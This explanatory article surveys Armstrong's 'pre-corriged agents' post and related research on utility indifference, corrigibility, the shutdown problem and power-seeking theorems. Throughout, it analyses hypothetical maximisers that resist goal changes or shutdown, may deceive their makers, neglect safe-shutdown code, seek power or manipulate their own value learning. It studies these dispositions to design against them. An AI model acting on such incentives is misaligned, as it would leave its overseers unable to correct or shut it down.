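# Armstrong's pre-corriged agents and the problem of preparing for a change of goals

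## Why an indifferent agent gives away what it will soon want

On 10 March 2015, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published "Resource gathering and pre-corriged agents" on the forum LessWrong. He had earlier devised a way to make an AI agent indifferent to a coming change of its goals. The post argues that such an agent will give away, for almost nothing, things that its new goals will need. Armstrong proposes adding a motive to keep resources for those later goals, and he calls an agent with this motive "pre-corriged". The post belongs to a long series of AI control proposals that he indexed under *New(ish) AI control ideas*.

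### Why a maximiser resists correction

The agents in the post maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. The agent's present utility function is u, and its makers will correct the agent by replacing u with v. The moment of replacement is called the transition. In the examples, u counts paperclips and v counts staples.

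A plain paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent a change to its goal. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 100 if its makers switch it to staples tonight. It judges both futures by its current goal, u, so it will give up as many as 900 paperclips to prevent the switch. Even an agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal has an incentive to stop them from installing that goal, and perhaps to deceive them, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility*.

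They call an agent with the opposite disposition "corrigible". A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and it preserves their ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems. Armstrong was one of the paper's four authors. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates the paper's first release to 18 October 2014, about five months before the post.

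To have something small enough to analyse, the four considered an agent with a shutdown button and made five demands of its utility function:

1. The agent must have an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It must have no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It must have an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
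5. Otherwise it must maximise its normal utility function.

Shutdown is a crude correction, but it fits the scheme of u and v, where u is the normal function and v rewards switching off safely.

The obvious construction scores the agent by u if nobody presses the button and by v if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in both directions. If v is too low, the agent will give up something it values to keep people away from the button. If v is too high, it will make similar sacrifices to bring about the shutdown, and an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its makers press it. Making the two expected scores equal at the start is not enough. If the agent then wins a lottery, it expects more from u than it did before and has a reason to avoid shutdown, so the balance has to be adjusted as the agent's prospects change. The problem is not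 limited to this construction. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems showing that an agent can meet a few conditions that look harmless and still, in many cases, try to cause or prevent its own shutdown, even when it must give up something it values to do so.

### Compensating the agent

Armstrong's method for keeping the balance is older than the word "corrigible". Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against its makers. A clever AI would plan for the detonator and seize it first. If the AI valued being destroyed as much as surviving, it would have no reason to take control of the detonator.

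Nobody knows what number the AI's utility function assigns to survival. Armstrong therefore places a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. The event nearly always lets the signal through and very occasionally blocks it. Among the possible worlds that share one history up to that event, the explosives go off in some and not in others. Armstrong's method leaves the utility of the survival worlds unchanged. It subtracts the average utility of the explosion worlds from the utility of each explosion world, then adds the average utility of the survival worlds. The two groups then have the same average whatever the original function was, so the engineers do not need to understand it. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event do not depend on how probable the explosion is, so the engineers can make it all but certain.

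The AI knows that the explosives will almost surely work, but it behaves as if they never would. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) prefers this to giving the AI a false belief about the button, because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. A limit of indifference is that the AI does not want to protect the button either, and may dismantle it if it needs the raw materials.

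*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O’Rourke, 2017) distinguishes effective disbelief, in which an agent behaves as if an event could never happen, from a seamless transition between reward functions. The seamless transition is the use of indifference that matters for the pre-corriged agent. Armstrong first explained it as fair compensation in an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. The post describes a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam need only give £9 a day to the malaria charity, and the donor then neither loses nor gains by switching. With an artificial agent, the designers can compensate it with utility instead of money.

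The workshop paper of 2015 does this with a formula. Before the transition the agent maximises u + K, where K is a constant left over from any earlier changes of goal. When the signal to change arrives, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + K

The terms do different jobs:

- v is the new utility function, and the only part that still varies with what the agent does from now on.
- E(v|u→v) is the amount of v the agent expects to achieve, given that the change goes through. Subtracting it takes away any windfall from acquiring a goal that happens to be easy to satisfy.
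- E(u|u→u) is the amount of u the agent would have expected to achieve had its goal stayed the same. Adding it compensates the agent for giving up u.
- K carries the old constants forward and affects no decision.

The notation u→u stands for an event, much like the one in the detonator case, in which a random process permanently blocks the signal to change. The chance of this is minute, and *Proper value learning through indifference* suggests 1 in 10^100. The event gives the phrase "had its goal stayed the same" a definite meaning that the agent can calculate with.

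Suppose that at the moment of change the agent would have expected to make 50 paperclips if it had stayed a paperclip maximiser, and now expects to make 80 staples as a staple maximiser. Its new utility is the number of staples, minus 80, plus 50, plus K. On average that comes to 50 + K, exactly what it expected before, so it neither gains nor loses from the change. If it makes 81 staples, its utility rises by one, so it tries to make as many as it can.

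Armstrong took two attempts to find the right term to subtract. In the first, he followed the donor's reasoning too closely and compensated the agent only for its expected loss as measured by its old goal. Suppose the new function v is the old function u minus 10. The agent behaves the same after the change, so it loses nothing by its old goal and gets no compensation, but its score drops by 10 at the transition, so it would resist. If v were u plus 10, it would sacrifice up to 10 units of value to bring the change about. Subtracting the expectation of the new function removes both incentives.

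By Theorem 4.1 of the workshop paper, if the utilities are bounded, the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the transition and as a pure v-maximiser after it, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. As long as u is unaffected, the agent doesn't care which new function it will come to maximise, or whether its present actions make v easier or harder to achieve later. At every moment before the change, it takes the action with the highest expected u *given that the signal fails*.

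Suppose an indifferent agent can add a to its expected u by acting now or b by acting later, and it knows that the transition will come in between. By Lemma 4.4, it waits if b is larger. For example, it might be able to make three paperclips today or five tomorrow, but its makers will switch its goal to staples tonight. It waits to make the five, but by tomorrow it cares about staples and makes no paperclips. An ordinary person who knew that their tastes would change overnight would make the three today. The indifferent agent also knows about the change, but this doesn't affect its choice because it plans as if the signal will fail.

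*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, takes a similar approach. It builds a corrigible version of nearly any goal from predictions of the reward an agent would get if it prevented updates without penalty. The paper claims that this makes agents corrigible with no loss of performance, which earlier work had not achieved, according to its abstract.

### The loan and the swap

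Until the transition, an indifferent agent gathers whatever a paperclip maximiser would, such as wire, machines and money. It even saves, because it plans for a long future of making paperclips. Some of that stock will be just as useful for making staples, and the later agent inherits it by luck. But the agent acquires and keeps nothing for the sake of v. Armstrong's post describes two ways for an outsider to profit from this.

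One example is a loan. The agent maximises u today and will maximise v tomorrow, and everyone knows it. Somebody asks it for £1,000,000 and promises to repay triple the amount tomorrow if the agent is still a u-maximiser. The agent agrees because a real u-maximiser would agree, and it behaves almost exactly like one. If the chance that the signal fails is one in a billion, which is higher than Armstrong's figure, the expected repayment is a billionth of £3,000,000, or about a third of a penny.

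The formula shows where the agent's reckoning goes astray. Let one pound buy either one paperclip or one staple, and leave out K.

| | Keeps the money | Lends the money |
|---|---|---|
| Expected paperclips if the signal fails | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Expected staples if the signal gets through | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Expected utility at the transition | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

If the agent keeps the money, it makes a million staples, but the million it expected to make are subtracted, leaving only the compensation for a million paperclips. If it lends the money, it expects no staples, so nothing is subtracted, and the compensation is for three million paperclips. Lending therefore looks three times as good. But an agent that lends the money will almost certainly end up with no paperclips, staples or money, only a credit for three million paperclips that it will never make.

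Armstrong thinks that methods for identifying agents and subagents might deal with the loan in particular. The loan's terms refer to the agent's own goals, which at least gives a designer something to look for. The other deal, a two-way swap, consists of ordinary trades that don't refer to the agent's goals.

Say the agent starts with 100 paperclips and 100 staples. Today it cares only about paperclips, so when a trader offers one paperclip for all the staples, it accepts and holds 101 paperclips. Overnight the transition takes place, and the agent now cares only about staples, of which it has none. When the trader comes back and offers one staple for all the paperclips, it accepts again. It ends with one staple, and the trader has everything else. Its utility has fallen from 100 to 0 by u, and from 100 to 1 by v. An agent is exploitable here if it would willingly accept each trade in a series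 that leaves it worse off by both its earlier and its later utility.

These prices are extreme because they assume that the trader has no competitors. A paperclip maximiser with several buyers for its staples would hold out for more paperclips. If both days' trades took place at one for one, the agent would hold 200 paperclips overnight and 200 staples the next day, and would have done rather well. It loses out because the trader charges a premium to sell the staples back. Since the agent is indifferent to its coming change of goals, it has no reason of its own today to refuse any offer for the staples above zero, however much it will want them tomorrow.

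### Selling the off switch

The post's discussion of the loan links to the corrigibility paper, which does not mention the loan but describes the same mistake with higher stakes.

Soares and colleagues give their agent one action, then a chance to see whether anyone has pressed the button, then a second action. They use a formula closely related to Armstrong's. If somebody presses the button, the agent's score is v, plus the u it could have expected had nobody pressed, minus the v it expects given the press. They prove that this agent chooses its first action solely by the u it expects if nobody presses the button. Theorem 6 follows directly: if one action is better than another by ε according to u and worse by δ according to v, the agent prefers it, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

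In their example, an agent on a building site is writing the software for heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time. Suppose the time is worth one unit of u, and machines that keep running after a shutdown are a disaster that lowers v by a million units. If the agent skips the work and the button is pressed, v falls by a million, but so does the amount the agent subtracts, and the compensation rises by one. The agent gains one unit overall, so it leaves out the safe halt. It treats its own shutdown code the same way whenever it rewrites itself, which violates the fourth of the five demands.

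*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a site of explanatory essays about AI alignment, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the new utility function, and credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Whatever the agent does to damage its prospects under the second function raises the offset by an equal amount, so it behaves as if it cared only about the first. The million pounds in the loan and the brakes on the building site are worth something to this agent only after the transition, so before then it will give up either one for any gain under the first function, however small.

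The two 2015 papers seem to disagree here. Soares and colleagues end their discussion of the building site by saying that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, though it still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs and so take bad gambles. But in the workshop paper they cite, Armstrong admits that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for "a small epsilon of extra value now".

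The two versions do not conflict about the gambles. Lending £1,000,000 for a third of a penny is a bad gamble that appeals only to an agent that acts as if the signal will fail. Soares and colleagues' agent plans as if nobody will press the button, which it can influence, while Armstrong's plans as if the signal will fail at random further along the wire. As long as the agent cannot influence that failure, it gains nothing by interfering with the button. Armstrong's version does solve a separate problem in the corrigibility paper, that agents may arrange to be shut down after bad news.

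It is harder to see how Armstrong's design prevents the failure on the building site. Machines that obey a shutdown command add nothing to u in a world where the signal fails, so Armstrong's agent has no more reason to put resources into them than the other agent has. Armstrong acknowledges a similar problem in a footnote, which says that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery for updating its values, or could create subagents without it. The footnote suggests that a small tweak to the framework may resolve this. Under the current formula, then, Armstrong's agent has no motive to resist the transition or to put resources into what the transition is for. The remark by Soares and colleagues is true of the untweaked design only if it means that the agent has no motive to resist.

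Armstrong says the sacrifices are not a design error, because "indifference requires this". The formula subtracts the value of v that the agent expects at the transition. Without that subtraction, an agent with a warehouse full of staples would expect a windfall at the transition and try to hasten it, while an agent that expected to score badly on v would try to delay it. Subtracting the expected v removes both motives, but it also means that, before the transition, the agent loses nothing by giving staples away.

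*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* generalizes this kind of conflict. It shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak indifference condition and a condition called "sane pure bets". The first seems necessary for an agent to be robustly indifferent to an event such as shutdown. The second constrains the agent's preferences between actions that leave the event equally probable. Lending the million pounds and keeping it are two such actions, because neither changes the chance of the transition.

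Soares and colleagues find a tension between their fourth requirement, that the agent preserve its shutdown behaviour, and their fifth, that it otherwise maximise its normal utility. An agent that acts exactly as a u-maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also give up some u to keep the button working. They ask how much time and effort the agent should spend on keeping it working, but don't give an amount. They note that "at all costs" is the wrong answer, because an agent with that instruction would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

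## An agent with no present goal that still gathers resources

The indifferent agent sells its staples for a single paperclip because they are worth nothing to it before the transition. To make it keep them, Armstrong needs to give it a motive to value useful things without favouring paperclips, staples or any other goal. The first half of his post describes a "resource gathering" agent, which has only this motive.

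### For paperclips or against them

In the simplest version, the agent does not yet know whether it will want more paperclips or fewer. Its utility is u if a future event X occurs and −u if it does not. X has a 50% chance of occurring, which the agent cannot change. Here u is the number of paperclips added to today's total, so destroying one counts as −1 under u and +1 under −u.

Suppose the agent has £10, that £1 pays for making or destroying one paperclip, and that the world already holds plenty of paperclips.

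| | Utility if X occurs | Utility if X does not occur | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 10 paperclips now | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Destroy 10 paperclips now | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the £10 until X is settled | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Making a paperclip today is a bet on X at even odds, so the agent gains nothing from it on average. If the agent waits until it learns about X, each pound it has kept will buy one point, whichever goal it turns out to have. It therefore hoards its money until it knows which goal it has.

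Until then it accepts any deal that leaves it with more money on average. It will destroy a thousand paperclips for a fee of £1, or make a thousand for the same fee, as long as the customer covers the costs. It will also bet its whole £10 on an even chance of tripling it or losing it all, because the bet leaves it with £15 on average.

This works only if the agent cannot influence X. Suppose that destroying a paperclip costs £2. The £10 is then worth 10 under u but only 5 under −u, which averages 7.5. The agent would pay up to £2.50 to make X certain, because u is cheaper to satisfy than −u. The zero point of u also matters. If u counted every paperclip in existence, and there were a million of them, the agent would score about a million if X occurred and about minus a million if it did not. It would then give up a pound to raise the chance of X by one in a million.

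Utility indifference can cancel incentives like these, but here Armstrong instead chooses an X that the agent cannot affect. He suggests a cosmological fact that will reach us from a distant galaxy.

### The committee president

The agent has no current preference about the number of paperclips, but it still has a special interest in them. Armstrong imagines a committee, headed by a Grand President, that decides how many paperclips the world should have. The agent would try desperately to become president, but would care little about the equivalent job for staples.

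A little algebra shows why. Once the agent knows about X, it will bring about either the highest u it can or the lowest u it can, with equal probability. Before then, the value of its position is

½ × (highest u − lowest u)

With £10 to spend at the original prices, this is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10. If the president can add or remove a thousand paperclips, the job is worth 1,000, and the agent would hand over all its money to get it. Control over staples doesn't widen the range of u.

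Armstrong's repair is to give the agent a probability distribution P over many utility functions, with P(u) = P(−u) for each one. Events outside the agent's control will update P at some future date. Until then the agent has what Armstrong calls "exactly zero motivations", because every gain under one function is cancelled by an equal loss under its opposite. It still accumulates resources, because each pair of opposites adds P(u) × (highest u − lowest u) to the value of its position, and resources widen these ranges. If P gives a quarter each to u, −u, v and −v, the agent values the staples job as much as the paperclips job, assuming the jobs carry equal powers. Money is especially valuable because it widens both ranges.

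The scale of each utility function now matters. A lone staple maximiser behaves the same whether it scores one point per staple or a thousand, but in a mixture, a thousand points per staple makes the range of v a thousand times wider, so the agent will care about almost nothing except control over staples. Armstrong therefore specifies that P ranges over actual utility functions, which can be compared and added. Adding a constant to u makes no difference, because it doesn't change the gap between the highest and lowest values.

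Some choices of P are poor. If P consists of a great many tiny variations on u, the agent again cares only about paperclips. But whether a variation is tiny also depends on scale. The function u + 0.01v is nearly the same as u if v gives one point per staple, but it mostly rewards staples if v gives 10,000 points per staple.

Armstrong suggests a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions with shorter descriptions. He isn't worried that this penalises combinations such as u + v, because an agent that might come to want more or fewer of either item already has reason to preserve its power over both. But a simplicity prior doesn't determine a function's scale, because "a thousand times the number of staples" takes barely longer to describe than "the number of staples".

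In a shorter forum note on the same agent, Armstrong had described it as completely ignorant of its future utility function, with the ignorance symmetric between each function and its opposite. A commenter thought this unworkable because complete ignorance suggests an improper prior, a set of weights that do not add up to 1, such as equal weights on infinitely many utility functions. An agent cannot calculate ordinary expected utilities from such a prior. With a proper prior, the commenter added, the agent can calculate them, but its best action depends on which prior it has.

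The repaired version answers the first half of this objection, because a simplicity prior can add up to 1. For the expectations to be finite, though, the utilities must also be bounded or the probabilities must fall fast enough. The second half still stands, because symmetry ensures that the agent has no present goal, but its designer's choice of P and of scales determines which resources it will want most. Resource-gathering agents can therefore be more or less "pure", but there is no single pure one.

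### A yardstick, and an attempt at subtraction

The post suggests that the agent could serve as an example of behaviour to avoid, or as a baseline for measuring how much other agents accumulate. For instance, an engineer could put a paperclip maximiser and a resource-gathering agent in the same situation and compare what each stockpiles.

A more ambitious idea in the forum note is to "subtract" a resource-gathering agent from an ordinary one. The resulting agent would pursue its own goal while trying to do badly by a resource gatherer's standards. If this worked, it would remove the drive for resources from an agent with any goal. Armstrong said only that the idea needed developing and might have merit.

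Armstrong soon thought less of the subtraction idea. *Forum Digest* (Fallenstein, 2015), a 24 March summary of posts on corrigibility and related topics, originally listed the agent among designs for low-impact AI. Armstrong replied that it did not belong there because subtraction did not seem a good idea, but that resource-gathering agents had other uses.

His reply gives no reason, but one difficulty is that a penalty on resources applies to the wire and money a paperclip maker needs as well as to any it hoards. A small penalty leaves a maximiser with plenty of reason to accumulate resources, while a large one stops it from doing its job. The agent might also avoid the penalty by giving its resources to another machine that makes paperclips for it.

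### Theorems about power

Armstrong's agent gathers resources because its designer has made its possible goals symmetric. Alexander Turner and several co-authors later studied agents that already know their goals, and asked how many of those goals would make it worth seeking power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

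POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is an average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at a wide range of goals.

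The theorems use permutations in place of u and −u. A permutation assigns the same rewards to different states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die immediately, or survive and finish at either a cherry or an apple. If these three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is better in the other four.

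More generally, if one choice leads to options that include a copy of those another choice offers, then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid it for most reward functions.

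Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that "most" means most permutations. Designers try to choose good reward functions, so some permutations may be much more likely than others in practice.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe an agent closer to Armstrong's. It learns its true reward function only later, at a time it cannot influence. They compare it to an Uber driver without a passenger, who might wait within easy reach of many likely customers. They prove that the agent should balance the average reward it collects while waiting against the POWER of the state it will be in when it learns its goal. If the average reward is the same in every state, the agent should consider only POWER.

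Armstrong's condition P(u) = P(−u) makes the average zero everywhere, so in this setting his agent maximises only POWER. The three also warn that this may be a bad idea when people share the agent's environment, because the agent might prevent them from correcting it or move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

### How far the theorems reach

The original theorems apply only to agents that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop this requirement and show that a decision procedure need only be "retargetable". Roughly, this means whenever its settings lead it to choose the smaller set of outcomes, some permutation of those settings leads it to choose the larger set instead. But they caution that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Training uses rewards to adjust a neural network, which does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

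Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's goals and environment. His agent's utility function over final outcomes is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one. If the larger position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

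But most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict these choices. Suppose there are five possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other four equally likely. The boost raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/7 and leaves 1/7 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one expects a utility of 1 from the veto and 6/7 from the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome expects 1/4 from the veto and 3/7 from the boost. We can't predict whether a random agent will prefer the veto or the boost without knowing how common each kind of agent is.

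The forum commenter had made much the same point about priors. Armstrong's symmetry settles this example because the two agents' utilities are opposites apart from a constant, and P gives opposites equal weight. The boost does slightly better, averaging 9/14 against 5/8. But symmetry between opposites cannot settle the choice between the paperclips job and the staples job, which depends on how much weight P gives to each item. Tarsney thinks that power predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which leaves few options to trade away. Power may predict little in a world of many competing agents.

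Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown or keep options open falls well short of a tendency to disempower humanity. He cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also tests the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all these states are much alike, counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

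His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is unlikely to rob her just because swapping the two numbers would favour robbery. This is a good objection to predicting what a trained system will want by counting permutations. It doesn't apply to Armstrong's agent, which hoards because its designer has given it both u and −u as goals it may actually come to have. Whether the agent would enter Dreamland depends on P. If P covers only paperclips and staples, the agent will stay out, because there are no paperclips or staples to make or destroy inside.

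## The pre-corriged agent, which keeps resources for goals it does not yet have

Armstrong's resource-gathering agent saves everything and makes nothing until it learns its goal. His indifferent agent makes paperclips and saves nothing for the sake of later goals. The second half of the post combines them. The agent has a current utility u and knows that its makers will replace it with some v at a particular time. It may not know which v they will choose, but it has a probability distribution P over the candidates. Until the transition, Armstrong gives it the composite utility

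u + C Σv Q(v), where Q(v) = (P(v) + P(−v))/2

The constant C sets how much the agent cares about later goals compared with u. Q is the agent's forecast of those goals, changed so that each goal and its opposite get the average of their two probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its makers will want more staples and a 20% chance that they will want more nails. Q then gives 40% each to more staples and fewer staples, and 10% each to more nails and fewer nails. The agent therefore prepares mainly for work with staples, but does not yet want to make or destroy any. In Armstrong's words, it cares about "preserving flexibility in the (likely) correct areas".

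### Reading the formula as a lottery

As printed, the formula makes the agent's utility u + C, because the weights Q(v) add up to 1. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the agent's choices. Armstrong presumably means each weight to multiply its utility function, which gives u + C Σv Q(v)v. But if this is a fixed sum, each v cancels with −v, which has the same weight. The second term is then zero, so the agent just maximises u and has no reason to save resources.

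The agent has a reason to save only if the second part is a lottery. The lottery picks one v according to the probabilities in Q, the agent learns which v while it can still act, and its score is u plus C times that v. If £1 makes or destroys one staple, £10 is then worth 10C points whichever v is picked. *Guarded learning*, a later post on value learning, makes a similar comparison for an agent whose utility is half one function and half another. It shows that the agent's expected utility rises if it expects to learn more about its values, and is highest if it expects to find out at once which function is its own.

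The agent uses the lottery to evaluate plans, and its odds can differ from the agent's beliefs. Even if the agent is certain that its makers will choose staples, it plans as if a coin toss will decide between more staples and fewer.

### Dividing £10

This example is adapted from Armstrong's companion post "Less exploitable value-updating agent". The agent has £10 and can spend £1 to make a paperclip, make a staple or destroy a staple. It can make paperclips only today, and it plans as if it will learn tomorrow whether it wants more staples or fewer. Under u, the first five paperclips are worth 1 each and any more are worth 0.5 each. The same values apply to making staples under v and to destroying them under −v.

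| | Spend £10 on paperclips | Spend £5, keep £5 | Keep £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.25 | **7.5** | 6.25 | 1.875 |
| C = 1 | 7.5 | **10** | 7.5 |
| C = 3 | 7.5 | 20 | **22.5** |

The indifferent agent, for which C is 0, spends everything on paperclips. The pre-corriged agent does the same as long as C is below 0.5, because the first pound it keeps is worth C, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from the tenth paperclip. When C is between 0.5 and 2, it splits the money evenly. When C is above 2, even the tenth pound it keeps, at half of C, is worth more than the first paperclip, so it keeps all £10 and behaves like a pure resource gatherer.

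Armstrong says that changing C adjusts the balance between the two motives. In this example the adjustment is coarse, since raising C from 0.6 to 1.9 changes nothing and raising it a little further makes the agent stop work altogether. If returns diminished smoothly, the balance would shift more gradually. If they didn't diminish at all, the agent would switch from spending everything to saving everything at C = 1.

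The thresholds also depend on the units of v. If each staple counted double, they would fall to 0.25 and 1. A designer who wants a moderate amount of saving therefore has to know the prices the agent will face and the scale of utility functions that nobody has chosen yet. C lets a designer specify an amount of preparation, which Soares and colleagues left unspecified for the shutdown button, but the post gives no method for choosing that amount.

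### What a trader can still buy cheaply

In the swap, a trader offers paperclips today for things the agent will need tomorrow. Suppose the agent owns a machine that can either make 100 staples or melt down 100. The indifferent agent will sell it for one paperclip. If we ignore diminishing returns, the pre-corriged agent values the machine at 100C paperclips, because it will be useful whichever goal is drawn, and so refuses any lower offer. It protects its money for the same reason.

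Finished staples, however, add nothing to the composite utility, because a hundred staples are worth +100 under v and −100 under −v, and Q gives these equal weight. The trader can still buy them all for one paperclip, even if the agent is certain that it will want staples tomorrow. The second trade then goes just as it did for the indifferent agent.

The cancellation is exact only if the agent could not get rid of the staples after learning that it wanted fewer. If v counts only the staples the agent owns, and the agent could then give them away freely, they would be worth 100 under v and 0 under −v. The average is 50, so the agent would not trade them for fewer than 50C paperclips. A machine that can only make staples is also worth 50C, because the agent could leave it idle. A machine that can only melt staples is worth the same, even to an agent that knows it will never want to use it.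 The agent will give up paperclips to be able to choose later, but not for a result that is already fixed, even if it is sure it will want that result.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales describes an argument that a series of trades can lead an agent to a guaranteed loss unless it maximises expected utility, and that sophisticated AI systems will therefore probably behave as maximisers. The pre-corriged agent is an unusual case because it can be exploited even though it maximises expected utility at every moment. It loses to the trader because its utility function changes overnight.

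### Why opposites keep equal weight

Armstrong admits that the agent is only "less exploitable", because P and Q differ. He notes that in the worst case, P(v) is 0 while Q(v) is 0.5. This happens when the agent is certain to be given −v, so half of its preparation is for a goal it will never have.

Armstrong rejects the obvious repair, which is to use P itself, because the agent would no longer be a u-maximiser at present, and he wants to keep it at least "somewhat" of one. Under this repair, an agent that is certain to want staples would have the utility u + Cv. It would value finished staples as much as it should, but it would also start making them today.

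Symmetry helps u less than this suggests. In the £10 example with C = 1, the pre-corriged agent and an agent with the utility u + Cv both make five paperclips. The pre-corriged agent keeps the other £5, while the u + Cv agent spends it on five staples. If their makers decide overnight that they want nails instead, the pre-corriged agent can still buy nails, but the other agent has five unwanted staples.

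Armstrong also doubts that the gap between P and Q matters much in practice. He compares the agent to an investor who wants to buy long-term stock options but currently has no interest in any stocks. Other people do want stocks, so the investor would be stupid to trade them at prices far from the majority opinion. Similarly, an agent that cares nothing for its staples today can still ask the market price for them. He adds that general measures against blackmail or exploitation might help.

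This reply is good where there is a market, but it doesn't support the composite utility, because a plain u-maximiser with other buyers would hold out for a better price too. A market price also doesn't protect something that only the agent's makers value, such as a working shutdown mechanism.

### The loan

Armstrong introduces the composite utility as a remedy for the swap. He doesn't claim that it would make the agent refuse to lend £1,000,000 to a borrower who will repay threefold only if the agent's goal has not changed. Refusal may seem to follow because the agent values money for its later goals, but its answer depends on how it judges a bet on its own transition, which Armstrong doesn't explain in the post.

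If a designer applies the indifference formula to the whole composite utility, the agent plans as if the signal to change will fail. In that case the borrower repays £3,000,000, and as long as the money arrives before the draw, the agent can do three times as much under u, v or −v. So it makes the loan, and its interest in saving gives it a further reason to do so.

A designer could instead have the agent evaluate u as if the signal fails and its savings as if the signal gets through. If each pound buys one paperclip or staple, with no diminishing returns, lending scores 3,000,000 and keeping the money scores 1,000,000 + C × 1,000,000, so the agent refuses to lend if C is above 2. But a borrower who will almost certainly never have to repay can just as easily promise a hundredfold return, and then the agent would refuse only if C were above 99.

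If the agent used the true probability of the transition for everything, without compensation, it would turn the borrower away at once. It would also have a reason to prevent the transition, since its later self would make no paperclips.

### More than one change of goal

Armstrong extends the design to several changes by working backwards. Suppose the makers will switch the agent from paperclips to staples or nails tomorrow, and to something else next week. Between the two changes, the agent will need a composite utility that combines its new goal with saving resources for the next one. Today's P therefore ranges over these composite utilities, and the same formula turns them into today's utility. The result is also a composite utility, so a designer can repeat the step for further changes.

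Goals that include saving can still be paired with opposites. The opposite of "make staples and save for next week" is "destroy staples and save for next week", because the savings already serve each later goal and its opposite equally.

C matters more when the goal changes repeatedly. If every step uses the same C, goals that arrive after ten changes have a weight of C to the tenth power. For C = 2 this is 1,024, so the agent cares far more about its last goal than its present one. For C = 0.5 it is about a thousandth. Armstrong leaves C out of the formula at this step, which is the same as setting it to 1 and gives all the goals equal weight. The construction also has to begin from the last change, but people who build a corrigible agent may not know how many changes there will be, because they may want to correct it whenever they find a mistake.

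Indifference has to be applied whenever the makers replace u. It also has to be applied whenever an update of P alters Q, because this changes the composite utility even though u stays the same.

For example, suppose £1 can make or destroy one staple or two nails, again without diminishing returns, and the agent thinks its makers are equally likely to choose staples or nails. Its £10 is worth 10C if the draw concerns staples and 20C if it concerns nails, or 15C on average. News that the makers have settled on nails would raise this to 20C, so the agent has a reason to cause such news. Compensation removes that reason by subtracting the 20C that the agent now expects and adding the 15C that it would have expected without the news. The agent's expected value stays at 15C, and it then prepares for nails.

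In *Indifference multiple changes multiple agents*, Armstrong later developed a formalism with Henrik Åslund for several agents that are all indifferent to changes in their own reward functions.

### Steering the choice of v

Without that second use of indifference, the pre-corriged agent would be less corrigible than the agent it replaces. *Learning values versus indifference* contrasts the indifferent agent with one that is uncertain about its values. The uncertain agent wants to learn more and to preserve the learning process, but it also wants to manipulate the result.

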